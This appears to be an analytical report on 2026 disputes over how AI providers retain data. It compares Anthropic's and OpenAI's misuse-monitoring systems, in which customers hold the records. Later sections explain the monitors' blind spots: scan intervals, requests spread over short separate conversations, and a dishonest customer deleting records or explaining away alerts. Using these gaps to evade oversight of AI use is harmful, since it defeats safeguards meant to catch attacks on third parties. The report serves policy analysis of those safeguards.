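In all versions, Anthropic promises to log every access in a form that reviewers cannot alter. The later wording may describe the same practice more accurately, but a customer's lawyers have to go by the text. The words "for example" allow for other ways to access the data, and an automated flag is a much lower threshold for access than an investigation.

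Anthropic's *Access Transparency* explains that eligible customers could also ask for a record of each time an Anthropic employee viewed their content. Anthropic keeps these records in a signed log that the customer can verify independently. Automated processing can create an entry only to record that Anthropic has preserved some content, so routine scans are not logged. A law firm with this feature would learn that an Anthropic employee had read a client's document, but only afterwards.

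Customers on Amazon Bedrock first had to find out which company would hold their prompts. An unsigned commentary published by The Context on 11 June, *Mythos Has a Hidden Price* (2026), interpreted the terms to mean that data would pass from AWS to Anthropic. By July, Anthropic's help page said that data retained on Bedrock "stays in AWS", and Anthropic used the same words in October. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had changed the arrangement or only its explanation. Bedrock is also easy to confuse with the Claude Platform, which AWS offers too, but where Anthropic handles the retained data itself. Two companies could therefore use the same model through Amazon and have their prompts held by different firms.

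### Why customers objected

Many businesses could not accept these controls, however strict, because their duties depend on who holds the data. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* singles out customers bound by attorney-client privilege, the American health-privacy law HIPAA and financial confidentiality.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court. A lawyer who lets outsiders see the material can weaken that protection, so law firms have good reason to worry about an Anthropic employee opening a client's file, even to look for hackers. Hospitals and banks face similar limits on who may see patients' records or information that could move a share price. Their own staff already have the training and clearance to review such material. Customers therefore told Anthropic that any human reviewer had to be one of their own employees.

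The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows companies to use outside processors that store personal data. Willing (2026) writes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, which is too strong as a general rule. The Next Web more cautiously calls retention by the provider "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records. The customer still has to justify and document the storage, which is a considerable practical obstacle.

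Even a business with no special legal duty may have made promises to its clients. When a company adds another firm that stores sensitive data, it often has to notify its customers and change its contracts with them. Adding one new model could require the insurer with the claims software to write to every corporate client whose accident reports pass through it. OpenAI likewise argued in August that mandatory retention can conflict with what organisations have promised to the people they serve.

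Help Net Security concludes that customers objected only to who would do the review, not to review itself. This fits the banks, which already monitor their own employees, but other customers had broader concerns. In lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a developer objected that Anthropic promised to delete data after 30 days only "in almost all cases", wording he thought would let the company keep it as long as it liked. He added that with a coding agent, "all traffic" means practically the whole codebase.

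Donald McFarlane, a board member of the security company Xcape, told Global Security Mag that thousands of mundane interactions can together reveal extremely sensitive information about a person or company. A provider that gets better at inferring intentions from scattered requests could also learn more about an honest customer's plans.

### Courts and intruders

Once a provider stores prompts, other people can try to get them, and the provider's promises don't bind those people. In 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased, in The New York Times' copyright case against the company. OpenAI said ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

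The order gives customers a concrete reason to refuse 30-day retention. Anthropic's rule exempts data the company is legally required to keep. If a court issued a similar order against Anthropic, a hospital's prompts to Fable 5 could stay in storage for years because of an unrelated lawsuit. The other side wouldn't automatically receive the prompts, but the hospital would lose the deletion date it had relied on. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has addressed whether a court could also reach logs held on a customer's own servers in a suit against the AI company.

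The most relevant evidence on intruders is a study that the industrial security firm Dragos published on 19 November 2026. From July to November, researchers led by HD Moore sent nearly two million prompts to AI services, each containing a fake credential or secret web address unique to that request. If anyone later used one of these "canaries", the researchers knew which request it came from. McDaniel (2026) reports in *Dragos Canary Study* that the researchers traced about 2,000 routes from customer to model and found at least three breached providers, none of which knew about the breach until the researchers told them.

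Attackers stole a couple of hundred fake AWS keys, tried some of them within hours, and used them to make tens of thousands of calls to AWS. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, adds that attackers obtained some prompts that the provider had rejected before the model ran. Moore took this as a sign that the attackers were copying data where requests entered the system.

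The breached companies host models for others. Customers often reach these hosts through a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many hosts, or through a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets the work. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, one of these routers, cut off three hosts and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter and Dragos have not named the three hosts. Moore advises companies that can't run models themselves to deal directly with a major provider, and Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* stresses that the study does not show all AI providers expose conversations. The study is therefore weak evidence that somebody would break into Anthropic's or Amazon's logs.

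The study also gives reason to doubt that ZDR keeps prompts safe. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems opened secret links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, including about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. McDaniel, whose employer GitGuardian sells tools for keeping credentials out of prompts, writes that privacy settings were binding only on the first company in the chain. Zero retention also doesn't stop an intruder from copying requests as they arrive.

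ZDR limits how many past prompts an intruder can steal. Someone who spends one day inside a provider gets one day of prompts if the provider stores nothing, and up to 31 days of prompts if they also reach a 30-day log. The customers were therefore right that retention adds to the damage from a breach, although the study appeared too late to influence the June rule or its reversal.

### What customers did

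Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, though it sold Fable 5 to customers through Foundry. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of ZDR before it would offer the latest model in its products. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. The consultancy Booz Allen barred its employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work involving proprietary software.

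Global Security Mag does not date the last three decisions it reports, but one of the experts it quotes mentions OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which OpenAI announced in September. Some of these firms may therefore still have been holding back after Anthropic relaxed the rule. Palantir's demand would make sense at that point, since customers had learned that Anthropic could withdraw ZDR from a new model.

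The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI tests, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 for a different reason. Doing so would have exposed its private questions. No law protects these questions, but a test loses much of its value if an AI company has a copy, even if the company promises not to train on it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says that many businesses also declined to use the model, but gives no number.

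The security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe endorsed the retention rule on Anthropic's help page in June, but Anthropic had removed their statements by July. In August, Bloomberg named Databricks among the companies testing OpenAI's alternative, and in September Stripe said it would keep its conversation logs in its own AWS environment. Stripe could consistently support retention and still want to hold the data itself, which it evidently preferred once Anthropic offered that option.

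### The case for ordinary logging

Some security professionals thought the customers were overreacting. John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, called the dispute "kind of insane" and compared it to the outcry when companies first moved their data to Microsoft's and Google's clouds. He says people got used to that and that logging is a fundamental part of security. Businesses already keep logs of database transactions, email and employees' activity, often because rules require it. He advises anyone with data too sensitive for a 30-day log to run an open-weight model on their own computers, as his company does.

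Strand is right that a business with no record of what its AI agents did is badly run. In most of his examples, though, the business keeps the logs for its own use and decides who may read them. These examples show that somebody should record the prompts, but the customers objected to Anthropic doing it. A bank could agree with everything Strand says about logging and still insist on keeping the logs itself.

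Steven Swift, the managing director of Suzu Labs, says that Anthropic has to keep logs for a time to find and counter new abuse techniques, and that building adequate safeguards without them is practically impossible. The past incidents support this, though a provider could get some of the material it needs from customers who don't have ZDR.

Swift also expected that all new models would require retention and that Anthropic would extend the rule to older ones. He reasoned that frontier laboratories have little to gain from offering ZDR, but he seems to have underestimated how much it could help them win each other's customers.

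### Retaining records alone

Anthropic had foreseen this in its risk report of 14 August. It called retention essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests, but admitted that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to ZDR and expected "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes the passage in its account of what OpenAI did five days later.

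On 19 August, OpenAI announced that eligible business customers would keep ZDR on its most advanced models. It agreed with Anthropic that patterns across requests matter, but said it could find them with Private Safety Processing, a system that sends OpenAI a narrow signal instead of the content. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI criticised "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal read the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. OpenAI had not yet published the technical details.

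A provider that is the only one to require retention loses money and may also detect less misuse. If a customer leaves for a rival that offers ZDR, the first provider can no longer monitor that customer's traffic, and loses even the classifier scores and account data it would have had under ZDR. A customer who takes Strand's advice and runs an open-weight model has no provider checking its requests.

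Customer departures can quickly cancel the benefit of retention. Suppose 100 ZDR customers each have one incident. Per-request checks catch 55% of incidents, and retention raises this to 65.8%. Both rates come from the harder simulation that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues ran for their clustering monitor. The numbers of customers who leave are invented.

| What the customers do | Incidents the first provider catches | Incidents any provider catches |
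|---|---|---|
| All 100 stay, with ZDR | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| All 100 accept retention | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| 65 accept; 25 go to a rival with ZDR; 10 run their own model | 42.8 | 56.5 |
| 60 accept; 25 go to a rival with ZDR; 15 run their own model | 39.5 | 53.2 |

In the last two cases, the first provider catches fewer incidents than it did under ZDR. Across all providers, detection improves slightly if 10 customers switch to their own models and gets worse if 15 do. The result would be better for Anthropic if the customers who leave are careful institutions that have few incidents or catch them on their own. It would be worse if attackers also move to the provider that keeps the least data, which they have good reason to do.

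If every major provider required retention, most customers would probably accept it because they would have fewer alternatives. But a provider that then offered ZDR would win business from the others, so no provider can easily keep the requirement on its own. Regulators could remove that advantage by requiring the same records from every provider, which the EU Code does not do.

### The partial reversal

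On 20 August, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote on X that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that keeps the data on infrastructure the customers control. The Stack reported at the time that the 30-day period was likely to remain. On 1 September, Anthropic announced the system as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, together with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Until the system was ready, eligible customers would have ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

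OpenAI's announcement can't fully explain the new system, because Anthropic had already spent months working on it with eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, according to Help Net Security. The association's members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Anthropic had a reason to look for an alternative before it faced competition from OpenAI, because some customers could not use the models.

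Competition better explains the interim arrangement. Anthropic could have kept the 30-day rule until the replacement was ready, as its safety argument implied it should, but 18 days after calling retention essential, it agreed to waive it for eligible customers for most of the autumn. Anthropic would still have had its per-request classifiers and the right to keep flagged content, and it may have judged that the approved customers posed little risk. But approving a customer does not protect against stolen credentials, which were one of Anthropic's reasons for the rule.

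Willing's headline, that Anthropic dropped the requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1, overstates the change. The interim offer covered only eligible customers' use of the Fable models. Anthropic's developer documentation still lists every Mythos and Fable model from 5 to 5.2 as requiring 30-day retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised ZDR.

Anthropic began rolling out an early version of the new system on 23 November. It kept the 30-day requirement for Mythos and Fable models but let customers store the records in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys, according to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Anthropic's software scans the records there and alerts both companies when it finds a possible attack. Anthropic can't open the conversations that triggered an alert, so the customer has to investigate and decide how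 to respond.

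## How does monitoring work when the customer keeps the records?

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards divide the work in the same way. While the provider serves the model, its systems write encrypted records that the customer holds. Automated checks later read related records together. If they find something, the customer gets the details and the provider gets only a safety signal, so the customer has to work out what happened.

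According to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic has since adopted much the same split. The main remaining difference is that OpenAI's system stores a selection of exchanges and Anthropic's stores all of them, which matters a great deal in an investigation.

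### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began rolling out its system to API customers in phases on 22 September. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a post by an AI consultancy, summarises the implementation guide that OpenAI wrote for customers. According to this summary and OpenAI's own announcement, a request passes through these steps:

1. The model answers, and per-request classifiers score the exchange, as they already do under plain ZDR.
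2. A classifier may refer the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy may select it. Other exchanges apparently leave no content behind.
3. The system encrypts the selected prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, on either Amazon's S3 or Microsoft's Azure.
4. The record expires after 30 days. The customer must make sure that its own clean-up rules don't delete it sooner.
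5. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is stored, but no copy of the record.
6. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges.
7. If they identify a risk, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and the severity.

Suppose the insurer's claims software sends 10,000 requests a night, a classifier refers one in 1,000, and the sampling policy picks one in 100. The insurer would then store about 110 exchanges a night, or roughly 3,300 of the 300,000 it sends in a month. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Convective gives the real rates. A higher rate would give the review more material to connect, but it would also put more of the insurer's claims data into a store that its staff have to protect.

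Referral and sampling probably serve different purposes. Referral collects exchanges that looked at least mildly suspicious on their own, such as either of the two conversations in OpenAI's example, about a company's software and its security tools. Sampling also collects exchanges that the classifier rated harmless, which lets OpenAI's systems estimate how often the classifier is wrong.

The review also needs a way to identify which records belong together, presumably the index. How much OpenAI learns about a customer therefore depends partly on what the index contains, which Convective does not describe. An index of record numbers and storage locations would reveal little. If each entry also included a time, a user identifier and the classifier's category, OpenAI would have a timeline of every suspicious exchange in the account, which is considerably more than one category and one severity.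 Gogia argues more generally that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information during that time.

OpenAI uses the safety signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't see the content even when the system has flagged it. A customer that disagrees with the decision can appeal by sharing whatever it thinks will help. For example, a security firm that had permission to attack a client's network could send OpenAI the contract and the relevant prompts. A customer can also keep its prompts secret, but then it has to persuade OpenAI without them.

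According to OpenAI's documentation, the exceptions for CSAM images and for features that store data still apply. For example, if the insurer submits its claims as a batch job, OpenAI keeps the application state until the insurer deletes it, whatever happens in the insurer's own storage. The system is only for approved API and enterprise customers. It doesn't cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT, from Free to Pro, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

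### The version with storage at OpenAI

OpenAI said in August that it was also developing an option for customers who don't want to run the storage themselves. OpenAI would store the content on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys and so could not read the content. Convective tells buyers to treat this as a different kind of trust, because the provider has the data but cannot open it.

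The nearest equivalent in OpenAI's November documentation is Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, but the documentation does not mention customer-held keys. It allows human review where the law requires it, which would make little sense if OpenAI could not decrypt the logs. It is therefore safer to assume that OpenAI can decrypt them and that a rule prevents its employees from reading them, unless a customer's contract states otherwise.

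OpenAI seems to select content for review in the same way as it does for customer-held records. It says it may retain flagged content and a sample of requests from its Decisions API for automated safety review, and that the same policy covers the Responses API.

A customer may also be moved to Private Retention without asking for it, since it is one of the arrangements that can replace ZDR if OpenAI withdraws a model from ZDR for that customer. Private Retention covers only three of OpenAI's interfaces, two for general text exchanges and the Decisions API, while ZDR also covers others, such as those for image generation and embeddings. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's health-care addendum can use Private Retention for patient data, even though OpenAI stores the records.

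### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The banks that advised Anthropic wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person would be allowed to look at the data. Help Net Security attributes these questions to Scott DePasquale, who runs the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk. Anthropic says that the customer holds both the data and the keys, and that its own employees never need to look. Its answer is least clear about what automated review can see.

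The insurer would first create storage in its own Amazon or Google account, choose the encryption keys and decide which employees have access. After each exchange with Claude, the system sends the prompt and the answer to that storage. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the service then "promptly" deletes its temporary copies, but gives no time limit. If the insurer uses the Mythos or Fable models, it has to keep the records for 30 days.

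Automated systems then analyse what Anthropic calls a rolling window of traffic, in which the oldest records drop out as new ones arrive, so it always covers the same length of recent history. The window can't be longer than the 30-day period, but Anthropic doesn't give its length. A one-hour window would miss an attacker who sends one revealing request a day. The systems look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs that somebody has stolen or leaked the customer's credentials. Help Net Security adds that they can also catch agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

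It isn't clear how often the scans happen. Metz reports that Anthropic's software will do "occasional 15-minute scans", according to Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models. Anews' *Anthropic rolls out zero-data-retention option for advanced AI models* (2026) retells Metz's report but says the scans happen "every 15 minutes". If Anews is right, an alert could reach the insurer within minutes of the decisive request. If each scan lasts 15 minutes, the delay depends on the gap between scans, which nobody has stated. Even scans every 15 minutes would leave some time to do damage, because an attacker as fast as GTG-1002 could send thousands of requests between them.

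When a scan finds a possible threat, the system creates an alert file called a Safety Case, which is unrelated to the structured safety arguments that researchers call by the same name. The file lists the harm categories, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the suspicious transcripts, but contains no prompts or answers. The insurer can collect it from its cloud storage or through an API and feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. The design suits companies with strict internal access rules, because a junior analyst can see that something has happened without being cleared to read a client's file. A colleague with clearance then uses the ID numbers to find the transcripts.

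Anthropic receives its own alert and some monitoring metadata, and expects customers to review the flagged transcripts and report back. Abdullahi advises customers on the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service for developers, to organise their teams to do this within seven calendar days. Without a reply, Anthropic can't tell whether the alert was correct.

Customers should check which options they have switched on. In its September announcement, Anthropic presented storage in the customer's account, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. As described, a customer could keep its records in its own account without ruling out review by Anthropic's employees. Reports on the November beta say that employees of Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot review the content at all, so Anthropic may have simplified the arrangement since.

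According to Abdullahi, the beta also does not cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, the containers in which Claude runs code, or the session data of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the customer's behalf. An insurer that uses these functions would still have some content at Anthropic. The beta also excludes workspaces set up for American health-care data, so hospitals that rely on them can't use the system, although hospitals were among the customers with the strongest reasons to object to Anthropic's 30-day rule.

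### Who runs the scan

Which company runs Anthropic's safeguards depends on where the customer buys the model. Help Net Security reports that AWS runs them on Bedrock and Google runs them for the Claude deployments it manages, with the entire data flow staying inside the operating company's environment. This matches Metz's description of Anthropic software that the cloud service runs. For the other platforms in beta, the operator listed in the table is inferred from who already handles the customer's data there.

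| Platform | Who runs the safeguards | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform | Anthropic (inferred) | Public beta |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic (inferred) | Public beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Public beta |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Google, where it manages the deployment; otherwise Anthropic (inferred) | Public beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Not announced | Planned |

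A bank that already trusts AWS with its data may prefer Bedrock because no additional company handles the prompts. Turow says that Anthropic also gets an alert, but if the entire flow stays inside AWS, it is unclear whether a Bedrock customer's alert goes to Anthropic, to AWS or to both. Where the alerts go determines which company could notice that several customers have the same problem.

The arrangement is less certain for companies that use Claude through another firm's product. Anthropic says it is working to support such products where they serve eligible customers. If the insurer bought its claims software from a vendor, someone would have to decide whether the vendor or the insurer stores the records, and which of them receives the Safety Case.

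### What it costs

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage, reading and writing data, key management, and egress (moving data out of the provider's network). Turow expects these fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage.

That is easy to believe for storage. Suppose each of the insurer's 10,000 nightly claims takes up one megabyte, mostly scanned pages. A month of records then comes to 300 gigabytes, which is small for a company of that size. The cost of reading them depends on how the scanner works. A scanner that reread the whole month every 15 minutes would read 300 gigabytes 96 times a day, or nearly 29 terabytes, while one that read each record only once would read 10 gigabytes a day.

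Turow's estimate is more plausible if the scanner reads each record once or a few times. But a scanner that doesn't reread old records needs scores, summaries or some other memory of them to connect today's request with last week's. Anthropic has not explained where this memory would be stored. If it is part of the monitoring metadata that Anthropic receives, Anthropic may hold more than an occasional alert.

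### A stolen key over ten days

In a hypothetical case, an insurer's claims software uses a single API key, which a contractor accidentally publishes along with some code. A thief finds the key and uses it for ten days to prepare and carry out an attack on a freight company. He sends 100 requests a day in short, separate conversations. The insurer's software sends 10,000 a day, so traffic on the key rises by only 1%.

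To keep the comparison fair, the example assumes that both systems detect the attack on day 6, when they link a request to one from the day before. It also assumes that OpenAI's classifier refers 20 of the thief's requests over the ten days, that the sampling policy picks one request in 100, and that OpenAI's full alert includes the text of the suspicious exchanges. In the table, "PSP" is Private Safety Processing and "EFS" is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

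| Day | What the thief does | Insurer with PSP | OpenAI | Insurer with EFS | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | Tests the key with harmless questions | Notices nothing; about 1 of his 100 requests is in its storage | Times and volume | Notices nothing; all 100 requests are in its storage | Times and volume |
| 2 to 4 | Asks about flaws in the freight company's remote-access software | Notices nothing; about 4 of 400 requests stored | Times and volume | Notices nothing; all 400 stored | Times and volume |
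| 5 (Friday) | Asks for a script that tries out passwords | Notices nothing; the script request is stored | A new index entry | Notices nothing; all 500 stored | Perhaps a classifier score |
| 6 (Saturday) | Asks how to avoid security tools | Receives a full alert, which nobody reads | Category and severity, such as "cyberattack, high" | Receives a Safety Case, which nobody reads | An alert with metadata |
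| 7 (Sunday) | Breaks into the freight company | Alert still unread | No more than on Saturday, unless new alerts arrive | Safety Case still unread | No more than on Saturday, unless new alerts arrive |
| 8 (Monday) | Has the model sort stolen files | Reads the alert; sees that somebody is planning an attack | Same | Reads the flagged transcripts and can search for others | Same |
| 9 | Continues | Finds that its claims software never sent these requests | Whatever the insurer tells it | Finds the same, for every request | Whatever the insurer tells it |
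| 10 | Loses access when the insurer replaces the key | Has about 30 of his 1,000 requests | Whatever the insurer tells it | Has all 1,000 | The insurer's report on the case |

The insurer detects the stolen key by comparing two records. Its claims software logs the requests it sends, while the provider's system records every request made with the key. A request that appears only in the provider's record must have come from outside the software. Under plain ZDR, the bill might still show the extra 100 requests, but the insurer could not learn what the thief had asked.

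With Anthropic's system, the insurer can reconstruct the whole attack, including what the thief knew about the freight company, when he got in and which files he had the model sort. With OpenAI's system, it has about 30 requests, but each could contain everything earlier in its conversation if the thief worked in long conversations. The requests would show much less if he opened a new conversation for each task.

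The insurer may not be able to open OpenAI's records by itself. The diagram in OpenAI's announcement contrasts the "full alerts" customers receive with the limited signal OpenAI receives, which suggests that the alert contains the relevant text. But OpenAI also says that customers can investigate using information in their own systems. The thief's requests never passed through the insurer's systems, so if the alert contained no text and the insurer couldn't decrypt the stored records, it would know only that something suspicious had happened.

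On the Saturday, OpenAI must decide whether to suspend an insurer's account that has produced a serious alert about hacking. The cause could be a stolen key, a dishonest employee or a security team testing the insurer's own network with permission. Suspending the account would stop the thief one day before he breaks in, but it would also stop the insurer's claims processing for the weekend. Anthropic faces the same decision, but its system also looks for signs of stolen credentials. If the Safety Case gave that as the category, Anthropic could phone the insurer with a specific warning. OpenAI's announcement doesn't list stolen credentials among the risks its system is meant to find.

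Provider-held logs would have helped most at this point. A reviewer at Anthropic could have opened the flagged exchange on Saturday and seen a request for a password-guessing script coming from claims software, which would have justified blocking the key at once. When the customer holds the records, the thief could keep access for the last four days if the insurer has nobody on duty at the weekend. The insurer's answer on day 10 would still arrive well within seven days of the alert.

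The freight company depends on the insurer even more. Neither provider knows the freight company's name, so neither can warn it as Anthropic warned the organisations that GTG-1002 had attacked. The insurer could warn it on Monday, but the insurer's lawyers may hesitate to tell a company they don't know that somebody used the insurer's account to attack it. The insurer also has to copy the thief's requests into a separate file before they expire, about a month after he sent them, or the police won't be able to see them.

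### How the scanner reads encrypted records

Encryption protects stored records, but a classifier or language model needs the actual words to judge whether a conversation is part of an attack. Methods for computing on encrypted data are still far too slow for a large model to scan a month of a company's traffic. Software therefore has to decrypt the records before each scan, and the text exists in readable form somewhere during the scan.

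*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objected in early September that both companies had promised that their employees couldn't see the content, but that this promise didn't cover their systems. On X, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic had said the monitoring was done by "automated systems we provide to you", which leaves open where those systems run. At that time, neither company had explained how its software would read the data.

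OpenAI has since produced an implementation guide and a technical white paper. According to Convective's summary of the guide, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record once the customer has turned on customer-managed keys. This wording implies that decryption requires both OpenAI's key and the customer's, but the summary does not specify which computer uses the two keys together.

OpenAI's other products suggest how this could work. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes Enterprise Key Management, which lets business customers encrypt stored data with their own keys. The customer keeps a master key in its own cloud account, and OpenAI never sees it. OpenAI encrypts the data with a second key, called a data key. The master key encrypts the data key, which OpenAI then stores next to the data. To read the data, OpenAI asks the customer's key service to decrypt the data key, then decrypts the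 data itself.

If Private Safety Processing works the same way, OpenAI's systems have access to the plain text during each review, with the customer's permission. The arrangement would still protect the insurer considerably. A thief who copied the stored records would get nothing readable, and one who also stole OpenAI's key still couldn't read them without the insurer's key service. The insurer could log every request to unlock a key, so it would know how often the scanner read its records. It could also refuse further requests, but that would stop the monitoring on which its access to the model presumably depends.

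The customer's keys can't protect text that the scanner has already decrypted. Somebody who controlled the computer on which the scanner runs could copy it, and so could an engineer who changed the scanner to save what it reads. How much this matters depends on where the scan happens:

- **In the provider's own systems.** The customer has to trust the provider's internal controls, much as it does when it sends the prompt in the first place.
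- **In the cloud platform's systems.** This seems to be the arrangement on Bedrock and for Google-managed Claude deployments. The customer has to trust a company that already stores its data.
- **In a sealed part of a processor**, which hides its contents even from whoever operates the machine. The customer then has to trust the hardware and the published code.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the reports on its beta make clear whether any of the scanning takes place in sealed hardware. OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts from OpenAI even while its model processes them. Until something like that is in general use, the model has to process every prompt in plain text under all four arrangements compared below. The scan therefore only gives the provider's systems access to content they have already processed, but it lets them read that content again up to 30 days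 later, whereas under plain ZDR they read it once.

Customers also know little about what counts as a threat. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticised both companies for not publishing their criteria for classifying something as a cyberattack or as unsafe. Without those criteria, a security firm can't estimate how many false alerts it would have to answer, and it could lose access to the model if it answered badly. The same article found no independent audit of either design. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested Anthropic's system privately, but they did so as prospective customers, and Anthropic has not published their results.

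Gogia expects verification to be the hard part. He considers OpenAI's design entirely feasible because security companies have used derived signals in place of raw data for a generation. He warns customers not to mistake it for a forensic record, and OpenAI does not claim that it is one. In the stolen-key example, the 30 stored requests could be enough to trigger an alert but too few to explain the attack.

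### The four arrangements compared

Customers must apply for Anthropic's beta, and completing the request form does not guarantee access. It is unclear whether the beta ended the interim ZDR that Anthropic had granted eligible customers on its Fable models. OpenAI's documentation still lists plain ZDR and ZDR with Private Safety Processing as separate controls. The table covers the version of Private Safety Processing in which the customer provides the storage.

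| | Plain ZDR | Provider-held 30-day logs | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content lies afterwards | Nowhere at the provider, apart from the exceptions | On the servers of the provider or cloud platform | Selected exchanges in the customer's S3 or Azure storage | All covered exchanges in the customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who holds the keys | Nobody, as there is nothing stored to encrypt | Usually the provider | OpenAI, plus the customer if it turns on customer-managed keys | The customer |
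| Who can read it | The customer, if it keeps its own log | Automated systems and the provider's approved reviewers | OpenAI's automated systems; the customer through its alerts | Automated monitoring and the customer's chosen staff |
| What the provider learns | Account data and classifier scores; at Anthropic, also flagged content | Any content that its terms allow it to review | Category, severity and an index of stored records | An alert, monitoring metadata and the customer's report |
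| What the customer must do | Usually apply for approval; answer for its own users | Justify the storage to its clients and regulators | Provide storage, keep records for 30 days, investigate alerts | Provide storage, manage keys and access, review Safety Cases and report back |
| What the customer pays | The cost of its own logs, if any | Nothing extra | Presumably its own storage bill | Cloud charges for storage, reading, writing, egress and keys; no fee to Anthropic |
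| Availability in December 2026 | On approval at most providers; for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, only with express authorisation | The default for most business customers | In phases since 22 September, for eligible API customers | Public beta since 23 November, for eligible customers; not yet on Microsoft Foundry |

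## What can monitoring with customer-held records still miss?

The insurer with the stolen key is a favourable case for customer-held records. The insurer is honest, its security staff read their alerts on Monday, and the whole ten-day attack takes place in one account. Many real cases will lack at least one of these conditions.

### A customer that is the attacker

A consultancy that hacks its clients' competitors could be a paying customer with approved access. If the monitoring catches it, the full alert goes to the people responsible. They learn that they were detected and, with Anthropic's system, which transcripts triggered the alert. A dishonest customer would also value the "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected" that one customer praises in Anthropic's announcement.

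OpenAI gets its signal whether or not the customer responds, so it can act without the customer's cooperation. If the signal isn't enough, it can move the customer to Safety Retention, which lets OpenAI's staff read content that the classifiers flag from then on. But OpenAI has to give written notice first, so a guilty customer has time to stop or go elsewhere. The older records also stay in the customer's storage.

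Anthropic relies on the customer to explain an alert, and the consultancy would presumably reply that it had permission to test the target. The published accounts of the beta don't mention that Anthropic can demand the transcripts, so the company would have to either accept the explanation or suspend the account without seeing them.

The consultancy could also delete the records, since it owns the storage. The provider would probably notice, because its scanner would find expected records missing, and OpenAI keeps an index to compare with. But missing records are weak evidence of wrongdoing, because honest customers can lose them too, for instance through the automatic clean-up rules that OpenAI's guide tells them to check. Neither company's announcement explains what happens to a customer whose records are missing.

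Rewriting a record convincingly would be harder than deleting it. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the system stores prompts, answers and the model's reasoning in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly.

This protection may cause trouble for honest customers. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. If the team can't open the stored copies, it needs either a tool from Anthropic or its own log of the same exchanges. The insurer has no log of requests that a thief sent from elsewhere, so without such a tool it could have all 1,000 of the thief's requests in its storage and be unable to read any of them. Its advantage over an OpenAI customer, who would have about 30 of the requests, therefore depends on how Anthropic lets customers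 open flagged records, which Exame doesn't describe.

A dishonest employee is easier to deal with than a dishonest company, because the customer can send alerts to people outside the employee's team and check its audit log to see who has touched the records. Large companies already monitor their staff this way. But in a firm with only one administrator, the alerts may go to the person they are about.

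### Alerts that nobody can judge

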